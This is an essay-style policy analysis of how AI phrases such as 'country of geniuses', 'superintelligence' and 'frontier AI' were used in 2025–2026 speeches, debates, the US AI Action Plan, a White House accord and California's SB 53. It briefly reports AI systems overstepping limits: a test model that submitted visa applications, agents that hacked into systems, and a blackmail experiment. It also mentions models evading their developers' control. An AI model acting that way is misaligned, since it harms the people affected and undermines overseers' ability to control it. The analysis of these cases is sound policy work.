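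In the autumn of 2026, two alarming headlines did not use the phrase. *Inside the cult of Anthropic* (d'Ancona, 2026) called the company's founders "The 'good guys' who could kill us all". The summary under the headline contrasts their "pious claims" about preventing an apocalypse with their trillion-dollar share offering. The Verge had accused Amodei in 2024 of promising utopia to raise money, and d'Ancona made a similar complaint about the founders' promise of safety.

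The other headline, on Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* that November, ends with "Meta Chief Warns 'Superintelligence Is Arriving'". Like VentureBeat's headline of February 2025, it puts "warns" before a capability claim. The article does name the danger, which is that people could lose control of systems that improve themselves.

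## What ministers, legislators and official plans repeated

By early 2026 Amodei had used "country of geniuses" at two international summits, Anthropic had sent it to the White House, and editors had put it in headlines. But the phrase does not appear in the recommendations of the US AI Action Plan or in Michael Kratsios's speech at the New Delhi summit. Nor does it appear in speeches by two British ministers and an Australian one, in three House of Lords debates in January 2026, or in speeches that three US senators gave between February and July. Some of these speakers echoed the claim behind it, in two cases naming Amodei, and the Action Plan includes several measures that Anthropic had requested.

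### Half of Amodei's description

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, came closest. On 29 January 2026, in the week Amodei's second essay came out, he opened a Lords debate on whether Britain should seek an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He said that what Amodei calls "powerful AI" would be "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of the British Parliament.

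In *The Adolescence of Technology*, those words describe the 50 million inhabitants of an imaginary country. Hunt kept the description but left out the country, its population and the date of about 2027. He was quoting Amodei, but he only echoed the phrase "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". Because he named Amodei, this is much better evidence of borrowing than an unattributed echo would be.

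In the sentence after this description, Hunt also warned that individuals could develop biological weapons capable of killing millions or, in the worst case, all life on earth. He didn't need the metaphor for this, and it might have made his point harder to explain, because a speaker has to say why a country of geniuses is frightening. He then asked for more than Amodei has. Even in September 2026, Amodei wanted companies to keep training their models.

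Less than half an hour later, the Bishop of Hereford cited Amodei as an optimist who writes of "machines of love and grace", slightly misquoting the title of the 2024 essay. The essay's best-known phrase did not come up in the Lords. The bishop supported a moratorium too.

Peers cited much else from Anthropic that month, nearly all of it alarming. In the 8 January debate (Hansard, 2026), Lord Fairfax of Cameron said that Anthropic's chief executive put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Lord Goldsmith quoted him as saying that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. Baroness Cass read out a statement by Jack Clark that companies shouldn't make all the decisions about this technology by themselves. Peers mentioned the Chinese espionage campaign in all three debates and the blackmail experiment in two of them.

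ControlAI, which campaigns for a ban on developing superintelligence, supported Hunt and Fairfax, and Baroness Foster and Baroness Ritchie also thanked it. Its help may explain why these peers quoted the same company's gloomiest statements. A phrase that calls the machines geniuses would be of little use to a campaign for a ban. But Hansard doesn't show who chose which quotation, and newspapers had already printed some of them.

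The ministers who answered the debates repeated neither the phrase nor the 2027 forecast. Lord Leong came closest on 8 January, when he said that some experts believed artificial general intelligence could arrive by 2030. On 22 January, Earl Russell asked him how the government would keep meaningful human control over autonomous systems, and Leong mentioned the Moon landing, Henry Ford and £500 million for British AI in his reply (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Lloyd gave Hunt a fuller answer a week later. She described work by the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, to track abilities that could help AI evade human control, but said nobody could be sure how AI would develop over the next five, 10 or 20 years.

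### PhDs instead of Nobel Prize winners

The British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, made the strongest claim by a minister about AI capabilities in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world* (Kendall, 2026), an April 2026 speech at a defence think tank. She said that in about seven years AI models had gone from tasks that toddlers can do to "surpassing PHD level intelligence", and that their capabilities were doubling every four months instead of every eight. If the trend held, she said, by the end of 2027 AI would do in hours work that takes software engineers weeks.

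Kendall's forecast echoes, in weaker form, three of the six properties on Amodei's 2024 list. A PhD is a much lower standard than a Nobel Prize, and the long tasks are all in one field. If "weeks" means two 40-hour working weeks and "hours" means one eight-hour working day, the forecast implies ten times human speed, the bottom of Amodei's range. She described a single very fast engineer and did not mention the millions of copies that make up Amodei's "country".

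She probably didn't need Amodei for any of it. Her own department runs the AI Security Institute, and she reached the forecast by extending a trend. The trend was vague because "capabilities" have no obvious unit that can double, though such figures usually refer to the length of the tasks a model can complete. Her forecast is closer to Amodei's than any other official's echo of it, but there is also less evidence connecting it to him.

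Kendall used the forecast to argue for "greater control" by Britain over technology that a few foreign companies dominate. She promised investment in British AI firms and a plan for AI chips. She also made a rivalry claim, describing calls to pause AI as a "double betrayal" and arguing that other nations would exploit the technology to Britain's disadvantage. The speech included a risk claim too, about the cyber vulnerabilities that Anthropic's Mythos model could discover, which the institute had tested and confirmed. She called AI the "defining currency" of the age, as navies and railways had once been, a metaphor that presents AI as a resource for governments to accumulate and spend rather than something with plans of its own.

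Her junior minister, Kanishka Narayan, was more interested in who would be in charge. In a February speech to company founders, *Minister Narayan AI speech at Founders Forum* (2026), he asked whether people or technology would "wield agency", and promised that the government would use technology in the service of British workers and values. Two weeks later, in evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights for *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), he said that AI was a significant advance but that "we should not think of this as some radically new magical thing". The Labour MP Dame Chi Onwurah replied that its effects were new even if the method wasn't, and he agreed.

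Narayan also told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that he was glad people at the New Delhi summit had talked less about abstract, long-term questions and more about current harms, such as those to children. Amodei had told the same summit that a country of geniuses was increasingly close. Narayan's account of the week does not mention that forecast, though he may not have heard it.

Kratsios, the White House science adviser, led the American delegation to that summit. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (2026), he praised American systems for what they could already do and announced help for countries that wanted to buy them. He wanted governments to replace fear with hope and to stop building policy around "safety and speculative risks". He warned that regulators, in the name of safety, "increase the danger that these tools will be used for tyrannical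 control". Amodei also fears tyranny through AI, but from governments and companies that control very powerful systems, and he sees some regulation as protection against it.

Kratsios said adoption "remains the critical bottleneck", which is probably the best explanation for why "a country of geniuses" was no use to him. The phrase is a promise of much better models within a year or two, and he was trying to sell the ones that already existed.

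### The datacenter without the geniuses

Politicians did talk about datacenters, the other half of Amodei's phrase, in 2026. They discussed them as large buildings that used a lot of electricity and water, and that many of their voters didn't want nearby.

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont connected datacenters to Amodei's forecasts in a speech on 25 February (Congressional Record, 2026). He quoted Amodei by name twice, first as saying that people are only "a few years" from AI that is "better than humans at essentially everything", and then as calling AI "a general labor substitute for humans". Like Hunt, Sanders echoed the phrase by quoting other words of Amodei's.

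Sanders presented Amodei's predictions as an admission by the industry. He cited them alongside a forecast by Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft that AI would automate most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, and Jeff Bezos's plan to replace at least 600,000 Amazon workers with robots. "Labor substitute" suits this argument far better than "country of geniuses" because it describes what might happen to workers. Sanders also warned that people could lose control of superintelligent AI, and he rejected the rivalry claim outright, saying that nobody should win the contest with China. He then announced a bill to ban new AI datacenters, using Amodei's predictions to oppose the kind of construction that Anthropic had asked the White House to speed up.

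Two other senators set out plans for AI that July. Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, wanted more datacenters, but he acknowledged that 74% of voters in his state would oppose one in their community. In *Senator McCormick Unveils Vision for American AI Leadership in Major Address* (Office of Senator Dave McCormick, 2026), he says that he distrusts both "doomers" and "utopians", and that America is in "an existential race with Communist China". He used "existential" for a rival's victory, whereas Sanders had used it for the threat that AI poses to humanity. McCormick made an exception for models with credible biological, cyber or nuclear risks, which he thought needed extraordinary scrutiny.

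Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the Senate that "we're not putting this genie back in the bottle". The only line resembling Amodei's claim in *On the Senate Floor, Warner Unveils Comprehensive AI Agenda* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026) is that AI will help intelligence analysts process information "at a scale no human workforce ever could". This is at most a faint echo, because it describes a tool for analysts. Warner's policy was closer to Amodei's than his language was. Citing cyberattacks, theft and misuse, he proposed mandatory testing of the most advanced models, which Amodei had asked for the month before. He did not credit Anthropic in the speech, and he had worked on technology policy for years.

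The Australian assistant minister Andrew Charlton worried that his voters distrusted AI. His *Speech to AFR AI Summit* cited a survey in which only 30% of Australians believed that the benefits of AI outweighed the risks, the lowest share in 47 countries. He argued that Australia could "build this industry or rent it", and that it could build one only if people trusted it. To earn that trust, datacenter developers should bring their own renewable power and pay their share of the cost of connecting to the grid. His audience was worried about power bills and profits going abroad, and a minister trying to reassure them would have little reason to describe AI as a country of 50 million superior minds.

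### Anthropic's six requests and the AI Action Plan

The US federal government's *2025 AI Action Plan* came out on 23 July 2025, four and a half months after Anthropic's submission. Its recommendations contain no forecast of Nobel-level AI or date for its arrival. Anthropic said the same day that many of the recommendations "reflect" what it had told the White House in March. The table compares the submission's six groups of requests with the plan's closest recommendations.

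| Anthropic's request | Nearest recommendation in the plan | What the plan left out |
|---|---|---|
| Federal testing of models for national security dangers | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for cyber and weapons risks, in partnership with developers | Any legal duty to test |
| Tighter export controls | Location checks on chips, more monitoring where smuggling is likely, new controls on parts of chipmaking machines | A ban on Nvidia's H20 chip; a lower limit on orders without review |
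| Better security at AI companies | Agencies help developers to resist hackers and insiders; new standards for high-security datacenters | Faster security clearances |
| 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027 | Faster permits, federal land for datacenters, a stronger grid | The figure and the date |
| AI throughout the federal government | Access to language models for every employee whose work could benefit | Very little |
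| Better economic data | Studies of jobs and wages, and a new AI Workforce Research Hub | New survey questions; a review of the tax base |

The plan includes the general aims of all six requests but omits many of the specific proposals. It leaves out the H20 ban and the target of 50 gigawatts by 2027, the two proposals that depended most on powerful AI arriving soon. Someone who didn't expect anything like a country of geniuses for fifteen years could have accepted most of what remained.

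On chips, the administration moved in the opposite direction. Anthropic complained that the administration had just reversed its policy on exporting the H20 to China, and quoted the plan's own sentence about denying adversaries computing power. It also improved its argument by pointing to memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip moves data in and out of its memory. Huawei, the Chinese manufacturer, made chips with more raw computing power than the H20, but no Chinese chip matched the H20's bandwidth. Bandwidth limits how much work a finished model can do on a task, and the newest models gave better answers when they could do more work. This came close to the argument missing from Anthropic's March submission, that more H20s would let China run more geniuses, but Anthropic still didn't use the phrase.

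Anthropic had also wanted to reduce the number of chips that a middle group of countries could order without a review. The administration dropped the whole system of country groups. In New Delhi, Kratsios presented this as a favour to India, which the old rules had put in a "second tier".

Anthropic had used the phrase to introduce only its request for economic data. The corresponding chapter of the plan opens with claims about opportunity, namely a "worker-first AI agenda" and a promise of new industries. It predicts that AI "will also transform how work gets done across all industries and occupations", which is fairly close to Anthropic's statement that the technology would transform the economy. The proposed research hub would prepare for "a range of potential AI impact levels". A country of geniuses could be at the top of that range, but this wording didn't require the US federal government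 to predict one. The chapter is blunter than Anthropic's about the economic risk, since it mentions displaced workers and money to retrain them.

In the chapter on science, the US federal government argues that AI predictions "are of little use if scientists cannot also increase the scale of experimentation", and recommends automated laboratories. This echoes a different part of Amodei's work, his 2024 list of things that would hold the geniuses back, which made much the same point. Any biologist who has had to wait for cells to grow could also have made it from experience.

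The plan's most direct risk claims are that powerful models may soon help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and that AI could help malicious people create harmful pathogens. It also says American models matter partly as "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess", which shifts attention from the models themselves to rivalry with other countries. The plan acknowledges that nobody fully understands how the most advanced models work, and says this unpredictability makes them hard to use in defence. It recommends research on controlling AI, but doesn't describe a model that acts against its makers.

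Anthropic praised that research. In its response to the plan, the company wrote only that powerful AI systems would arrive "in the coming years", although Clark had given Congress both a date and the phrase a month earlier.

### Influence or agreement

The word "reflect" suggests that the White House took the recommendations from Anthropic, which is unlikely for some of them. The plan relies on a deregulation order that Trump signed on 31 January 2025, five weeks before Anthropic made its recommendations. The administration wanted to build more power stations and datacenters anyway, and by July it had changed its rules on environmental review and on the use of AI by federal agencies.

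Other companies could also claim credit. OpenAI and Google answered the same request for information, many replies expressed concern about China, and almost any large AI company would benefit from quick permits and more government customers. Advisers who talked to both the companies and the White House may have passed some ideas between them, as ControlAI may have done in the Lords, but neither the recommendations nor Anthropic's response names any such advisers.

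Anthropic also counted its successes generously. It listed a new request for information about burdensome regulations among the measures to increase the government's own use of AI, but the plan puts that request in a chapter on removing red tape for private companies.

If Anthropic had real influence, it should show in the outcome of requests that few others made or that the administration was inclined to refuse. Its requests for an H20 ban and a lower limit on chip orders fit that description, and both failed. Its request on AI testing is a more likely example of influence. The administration had repealed Biden's executive order on AI, and at the Paris summit Vice President JD Vance had tried, as Kratsios later put it, to move the conversation "from safety to opportunity". An administration with those views might well have closed the government's small AI testing body, but it renamed the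 body and gave it more to do, much as Anthropic had asked.

However, the renaming came before the plan, and the defence and intelligence agencies had their own reasons to want to know what a model could do for a weapons programme. Anthropic may still have helped to persuade them, but if so, it was probably with its evidence that Claude was getting better at tasks related to biological weapons. The chapter with that evidence doesn't mention a country of geniuses.

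## "The Intelligence Age" and "superintelligence" in official use

"Country of geniuses" rarely appears in official documents that Anthropic didn't write. By contrast, President Trump ordered federal agencies in September 2026 to use "super intelligence", written as two words, in place of "artificial intelligence". OpenAI had earlier used "the Intelligence Age", Altman's name for the coming era, in its advice to the White House.

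### OpenAI's submission to the White House

Altman wrote in September 2024 that people would soon do things their grandparents would have thought were magic. His essay is mostly an opportunity claim, and SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman says superintelligence is on the way* (2024) highlighted his promise of "massive prosperity". But his sentence about the dawn of the Intelligence Age also said it would bring complex, high-stakes challenges. This was a vague risk claim because he didn't name a particular harm there. Fox Business' *Open AI CEO says AI 'superintelligence' is coming sooner than you think* put "dawn of the Intelligence Age" in its subheadline but left out the challenges. The headline of The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"* paired "Intelligence Age" with "next leap in prosperity".

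OpenAI's submission of 13 March 2025 uses "the Intelligence Age" twice, both times in the covering letter. Lehane (2025), the company's vice president for global affairs, credited Altman and wrote that "we are at the doorstep of the next leap in prosperity: the Intelligence Age". The quotation presents an opportunity and leaves out the challenges. In the next sentence, he asked for "freedom of intelligence", by which he meant the freedom to use and benefit from AGI. He saw two threats to that freedom, autocratic powers and "layers of laws and bureaucracy".

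Lehane's second use of the phrase is about copyright. He proposed a strategy to "extend the system's role into the Intelligence Age" that would protect authors, American leadership in AI and national security. This time he used the phrase as his own, without crediting Altman, and it means little more than "from now on". In the next sentence he warns about losing the lead to China.

Between the two uses, Lehane gave three principles of AI progress. The first is that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources spent on training and running it. Each equal step in intelligence therefore multiplies the cost by the same factor, so if one step multiplies it by ten, two steps multiply it by a hundred. Lehane justified the spending by saying that the economic value of those steps grows "super-exponentially". If value grew only exponentially with intelligence, it would rise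 as a fixed power of spending, which could still mean diminishing returns. Super-exponential growth eventually overtakes any fixed power, so a large enough investment would always pay off. He gave no figures to support this claim, although the case for ever larger investments depends on it.

The second principle is that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year. Lehane's example was the price per token (a word or part of a word), which fell 150-fold between GPT-4 in early 2023 and GPT-4o in mid-2024. At tenfold a year, it would have fallen only about 20-fold in those 16 months. The third is that computers now take one or two years to beat people on a new benchmark, down from 20. Lehane described how fast AI was improving but said much less about what it would become, whereas Anthropic had told the White House a week earlier what powerful AI would be able to do.

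On page 3, he warned that the Chinese Communist Party could compel DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, a claim about both rivalry and risk. On page 6, he said frontier models could worsen the risks of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. There he proposed that companies cooperate voluntarily with the federal government in exchange for protection from state laws on frontier model security. His example of such a law was SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophes. He didn't discuss models that escape human control.

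The word "age" makes that omission easy, because a reader can ask what the inhabitants of a country want, but an age has no inhabitants. If an age is arriving, the natural questions for a government are whether it is ready and whether another country will get there first. This suited OpenAI's submission, in which the company asked for quicker permits and fewer state laws, though it could have asked for both without mentioning an age.

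### Altman's testimony and later essays

Altman took a position close to Lehane's when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, though there is no confirmed use of "the Intelligence Age" in his testimony. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether NIST, the federal standards agency, should set standards for AI, he answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* (thezvi), a satirical paraphrase that uses quotation marks only for people's real words, includes the exchange. Altman also said that requiring developers to vet their systems before release would be "disastrous". He told Senator Brian Shatz that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid that it "could go too far and have really bad consequences".

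In 2023, Altman had asked the Senate for nearly the opposite. thezvi quotes Peter Wildeford, who recalled that Altman had proposed an agency to license powerful AI systems and had warned, "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Wildeford asked what had changed. thezvi guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with a different mood.

thezvi found almost no mention of catastrophic risks at the 2025 hearing and none of existential ones. Senator Tim Sheehy did mention Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, but as a joke, before he asked the witnesses how America could win the race. The same month, a House committee proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. This was much broader than the protection Lehane had requested, and thezvi's account gives no sign that the phrase had anything to do with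 it.

Altman repeated the promise of the Intelligence Age in later essays. In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, he wrote that intelligence "too cheap to meter" was within reach. The phrase comes from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who predicted in 1954 that the next generation would have electricity too cheap to meter. Utilities built nuclear power stations but continued to bill customers for electricity.

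ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Sam Altman envisions the gentle singularity* (2025) quotes a more careful version of the claim from the same essay, that the cost of intelligence "should eventually converge to near the cost of electricity". Altman put the average ChatGPT query at 0.34 watt-hours. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, one cent buys the electricity for about 200 queries. But a model that works alone for days uses far more electricity, and its provider would still want to meter its use.

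According to TechRepublic's *Sam Altman Reveals How Superintelligence Will Transform the 2030s*, Altman named two safety challenges at the end of the essay: aligning AI with humanity's long-term values, and making sure that superintelligence doesn't belong to only a few people. That September, in *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman (2025) suggested that people might eventually consider access to AI a fundamental human right. He used this idea, which is close to Lehane's "freedom of intelligence", to explain why OpenAI was planning so much more computing infrastructure.

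### "Superintelligence" before 2026

The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 about an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He put the opportunity and the risk in the same sentence, concluding that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

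Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* made its title the usual word. He used it for an intellect that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every field, a stricter standard than Amodei's "powerful AI". Salim (2024), in *What is AI superintelligence?*, called the book's title ominous and credited the book with spreading the idea that such systems might take over the world and destroy humanity. The subtitle, *Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, mentions danger, but the main title is no more alarming than "geniuses". Readers came to associate "superintelligence" with danger because of Bostrom's argument.

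OpenAI still used "superintelligence" as a warning in May 2023. In a post on the governance of superintelligence, Altman and his co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that within ten years AI systems might do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They thought the world would probably need an inspection body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Comparing AI to a corporation suited a proposal for regulation better than comparing it to a country would have, because corporations have owners and governments already regulate them.

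Sixteen months later, in *The Intelligence Age*, Altman used "superintelligence" mainly to predict prosperity. Mark Zuckerberg went further in July 2025 with an essay on "personal superintelligence". He promised everyone an AI system that would help them reach their own goals, and contrasted this with companies that wanted to automate all valuable work centrally. He also acknowledged new safety concerns and said that Meta would have to be careful about which models it released openly. But the word "personal" makes the technology sound like a home computer and shifts attention from whether anyone can control a superintelligence to who gets one.

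### Trump's new name for AI

The American government was warning about advanced AI before it changed its name for the technology. In the White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Trump wrote that advanced AI made the country stronger but introduced "new national security considerations". The order set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release. It seems to have been a reaction to the models' cyber risks, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

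MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports that on 22 September Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake". Kratsios used the new name the next day at the Security Council meeting where Amodei very probably talked about a country of geniuses.

Trump signed the renaming order, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. The full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*. Trump wrote in the order that the new term captures the "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology, and he praised its "limitless opportunities". The order contains claims about capability and opportunity but none about risk.

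For now, "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence, so the term implies little about capability. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises the legal definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. A spam filter meets that definition. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that would reflect more advanced capabilities.

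His motive was partly public relations. Hindustan Times says the change was an attempt to improve the public's increasingly negative view of AI, and cites a poll in which 73% of people opposed a new datacenter in their community. The new name may not help, since 53% of people in another poll, cited by Crowell & Moring, preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% "super intelligence". Elon Musk had already corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event when Trump said, in late November, that the Securities and Exchange Commission would make the term mandatory. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) notes that a binding rule would probably need a formal process and could face a free-speech challenge.

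### The White House accord

On the day he changed the name, Trump also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Brockman, who had helped write OpenAI's warning in 2023, signed for OpenAI. The one-page accord is voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but didn't sign.

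The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its provisions at length. Each company agreed to four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls that monitor what models can do, and their alignment, during training and use. They cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
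2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the rest and receives the reports.

The accord contains several risk claims, mostly in the first item. The accord's title includes "Super Intelligence", but the companies' central promise concerns anyone "training and deploying frontier models".

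None of the four layers obliges a company to delay a model that fails a check. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that the accord also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method. A company could hire an undemanding auditor and still keep its promise. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, saw a "giant loophole" in the deal and asked who audits the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI assurance services, so she has an interest in the answer, but it's a fair question.

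The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that it might make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. Crowell & Moring warns that the meetings could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development. The firm also compares the accord to the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from AI companies in 2023.

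### What followed by December

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to settle how the government should handle the technology. The force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", but discussed no new laws or rules.

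The Super Intelligence Force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned "all SI companies" that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action", and one of them began work on a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other problems. The warning uses the new name, but it is about how companies behave after an incident.

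The Justice Department announced its own Super Intelligence Task Force on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the task force's purpose as preventing misuse by foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters while protecting American leadership. This combines claims about risk with a claim about rivalry, but none of these claims requires machines smarter than people.

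On 3 December, officials met the six signatories and agreed on dates for the accord. The table's four deadlines for companies come from *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The other two dates follow from Trump's order and the adoption of the charter.

| Task | Responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Propose a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" | White House science adviser | 28 November 2026 |
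| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | The six companies | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for internal controls | The six companies | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for those controls in place | The six companies | 31 January 2027 |
| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | The six companies, which "will aim" to do so | 31 January 2027 |
| Settle how the government should handle the technology | Super Intelligence Force | 12 February 2027 |

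The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its promises. An outsider could check by January whether each company had hired an auditor, but not whether the auditor was competent.

### Two names for one dialogue

After Trump met Xi Jinping in September, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's statement a day later called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". This difference makes it harder to tell who has adopted the American term. For example, VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reports that Mao Ning, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, said that SI should benefit all humanity. But VOA, an American government broadcaster, was paraphrasing her, so "SI" may well be VOA's word rather than hers.

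The article uses "SI" in discussing two different concerns, rivalry and risk. The United States and nine partners had just signed a declaration on protecting SI supply chains, partly against theft and smuggling, which is mainly a concern about rivalry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected American and Chinese officials to discuss how to warn each other about SI safety problems and share ways of testing advanced systems. These risks gave the two rivals a reason to cooperate. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but it was still not working by mid-November.

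### The word or the incidents

Replacing "Super Intelligence" with "AI" in the accord would change its title but not the companies' duties. The reporting system and the auditor deadlines would also stay the same. Only the renaming order depends on the word, and it is the only one of these documents without a warning.

The accord's content suggests that the year's incidents mattered more. The companies promised to stop models from hacking into systems, which OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed their own agents had done. The White House used nearly the same wording again in December. Someone worried mainly about Good's intelligence explosion would have asked for controls on machines that improve themselves or resist being switched off. The June order also shows that Trump was willing to mention the dangers while still calling the technology AI.

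The best argument for the word's influence is that the accord calls for companies to monitor "alignment". People who worried about superintelligence long before any agent attacked a company did much to develop that idea. But AI companies already had alignment teams, and they would probably have brought the idea to the White House whatever Trump called the technology.

The new name could make Bostrom's warning harder to express. When Lord Hunt asked in January whether Britain should seek a moratorium on superintelligent AI, he meant machines far more capable than people. Trump's order requires American officials to use almost the same word for the America.gov chatbot that answers questions about government services.

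## "Frontier AI" and "pace the frontier" as phrases tied to risk

The researchers who brought "frontier AI" into policy in 2023 included danger in its definition. American state lawmakers later adopted the term but defined it by computing power and addressed danger in other clauses of their laws. The phrase "pace the frontier" builds on the same word. By December 2026, most of the industry's leaders supported it, though they disagreed about what it required.

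### A definition with the danger inside

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) used "frontier AI" for highly capable foundation models that "could possess dangerous capabilities sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers adapt to many uses. The paper's 24 authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and researchers from universities and think tanks. They argued that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that a developer can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and that the abilities then spread. They wanted safety standards, a register of frontier developers, and a way to enforce both.

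Under the earlier definition, calling a model "frontier" was a claim about risk, but the companies dropped the danger from the definition within weeks. On 26 July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, and defined frontier models as large models that exceed the capabilities of the most advanced existing ones. For its AI Safety Summit that November, the British government defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that "match or exceed" the most advanced models of the day. Both definitions are relative, so a model stops being "frontier" once better ones overtake it, even though it is no less able to help someone make a weapon.

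Britain's definition of "frontier AI" contained no warning about risk, but the summit it hosted tied the term to risk. Governments there signed a declaration that particular safety risks arise at the frontier of AI, and defined the frontier in the same sentence. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, a review of the field's vocabulary, cites the term's use at the summit as an example of a term becoming central to a government initiative, as "general-purpose AI" did in the EU's AI Act.

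### Helfrich's objection

Gina Helfrich of the University of Edinburgh argued in a 2024 article, *The harms of terminology*, that people should reject the term "frontier AI". In her view, people who regard AI as an existential risk spread the term through the British government, and this drew attention to speculative future disasters and away from harms that existing systems already cause. She also thought the term added to the hype about AI, and she objected to the colonial history of the word "frontier".

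The Consumer Federation of America (2025) said of regulation in general that a chatbot for children needs different rules from an algorithm that sets prices. Neither has to use a frontier model, so a government that focused only on frontier AI could miss both.

The case for the term "frontier AI" is that some problems concern only the most capable models. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends it for work on the most advanced models at a given time, but warns that AI governance should not focus on those models alone. That warning matches part of Helfrich's argument. The rest of her argument concerns both the word and policy priorities, and changing the word would fix only the first problem. For example, a summit on "the most capable general-purpose models" would have sounded less heroic but spent just as little time on pricing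 algorithms.

### Computing power in place of danger

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI used the same threshold.

An Nvidia H100 chip can do roughly 10^15 operations per second at best. If chips achieve 40% of that in practice, 100,000 of them would take about 29 days to reach the threshold of 10^26 operations. Only a few companies can afford this.

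| Text | What makes a model "frontier" | Where the danger stands |
|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Possible capabilities that severely threaten public safety | In the definition |
| Frontier Model Forum, July 2023 | More capability than existing models | In the forum's purpose |
| UK government, autumn 2023 | Capability equal to or above the best current models | In the summit's name and declaration |
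| SB 53, September 2025 | More than 10^26 operations in training | In a separate definition of "catastrophic risk" |

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The law therefore states the risk more exactly than the 2023 definitions do, but someone who quotes only "frontier model" omits that detail.

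The duties depend on revenue as well as computing power. Every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. It must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

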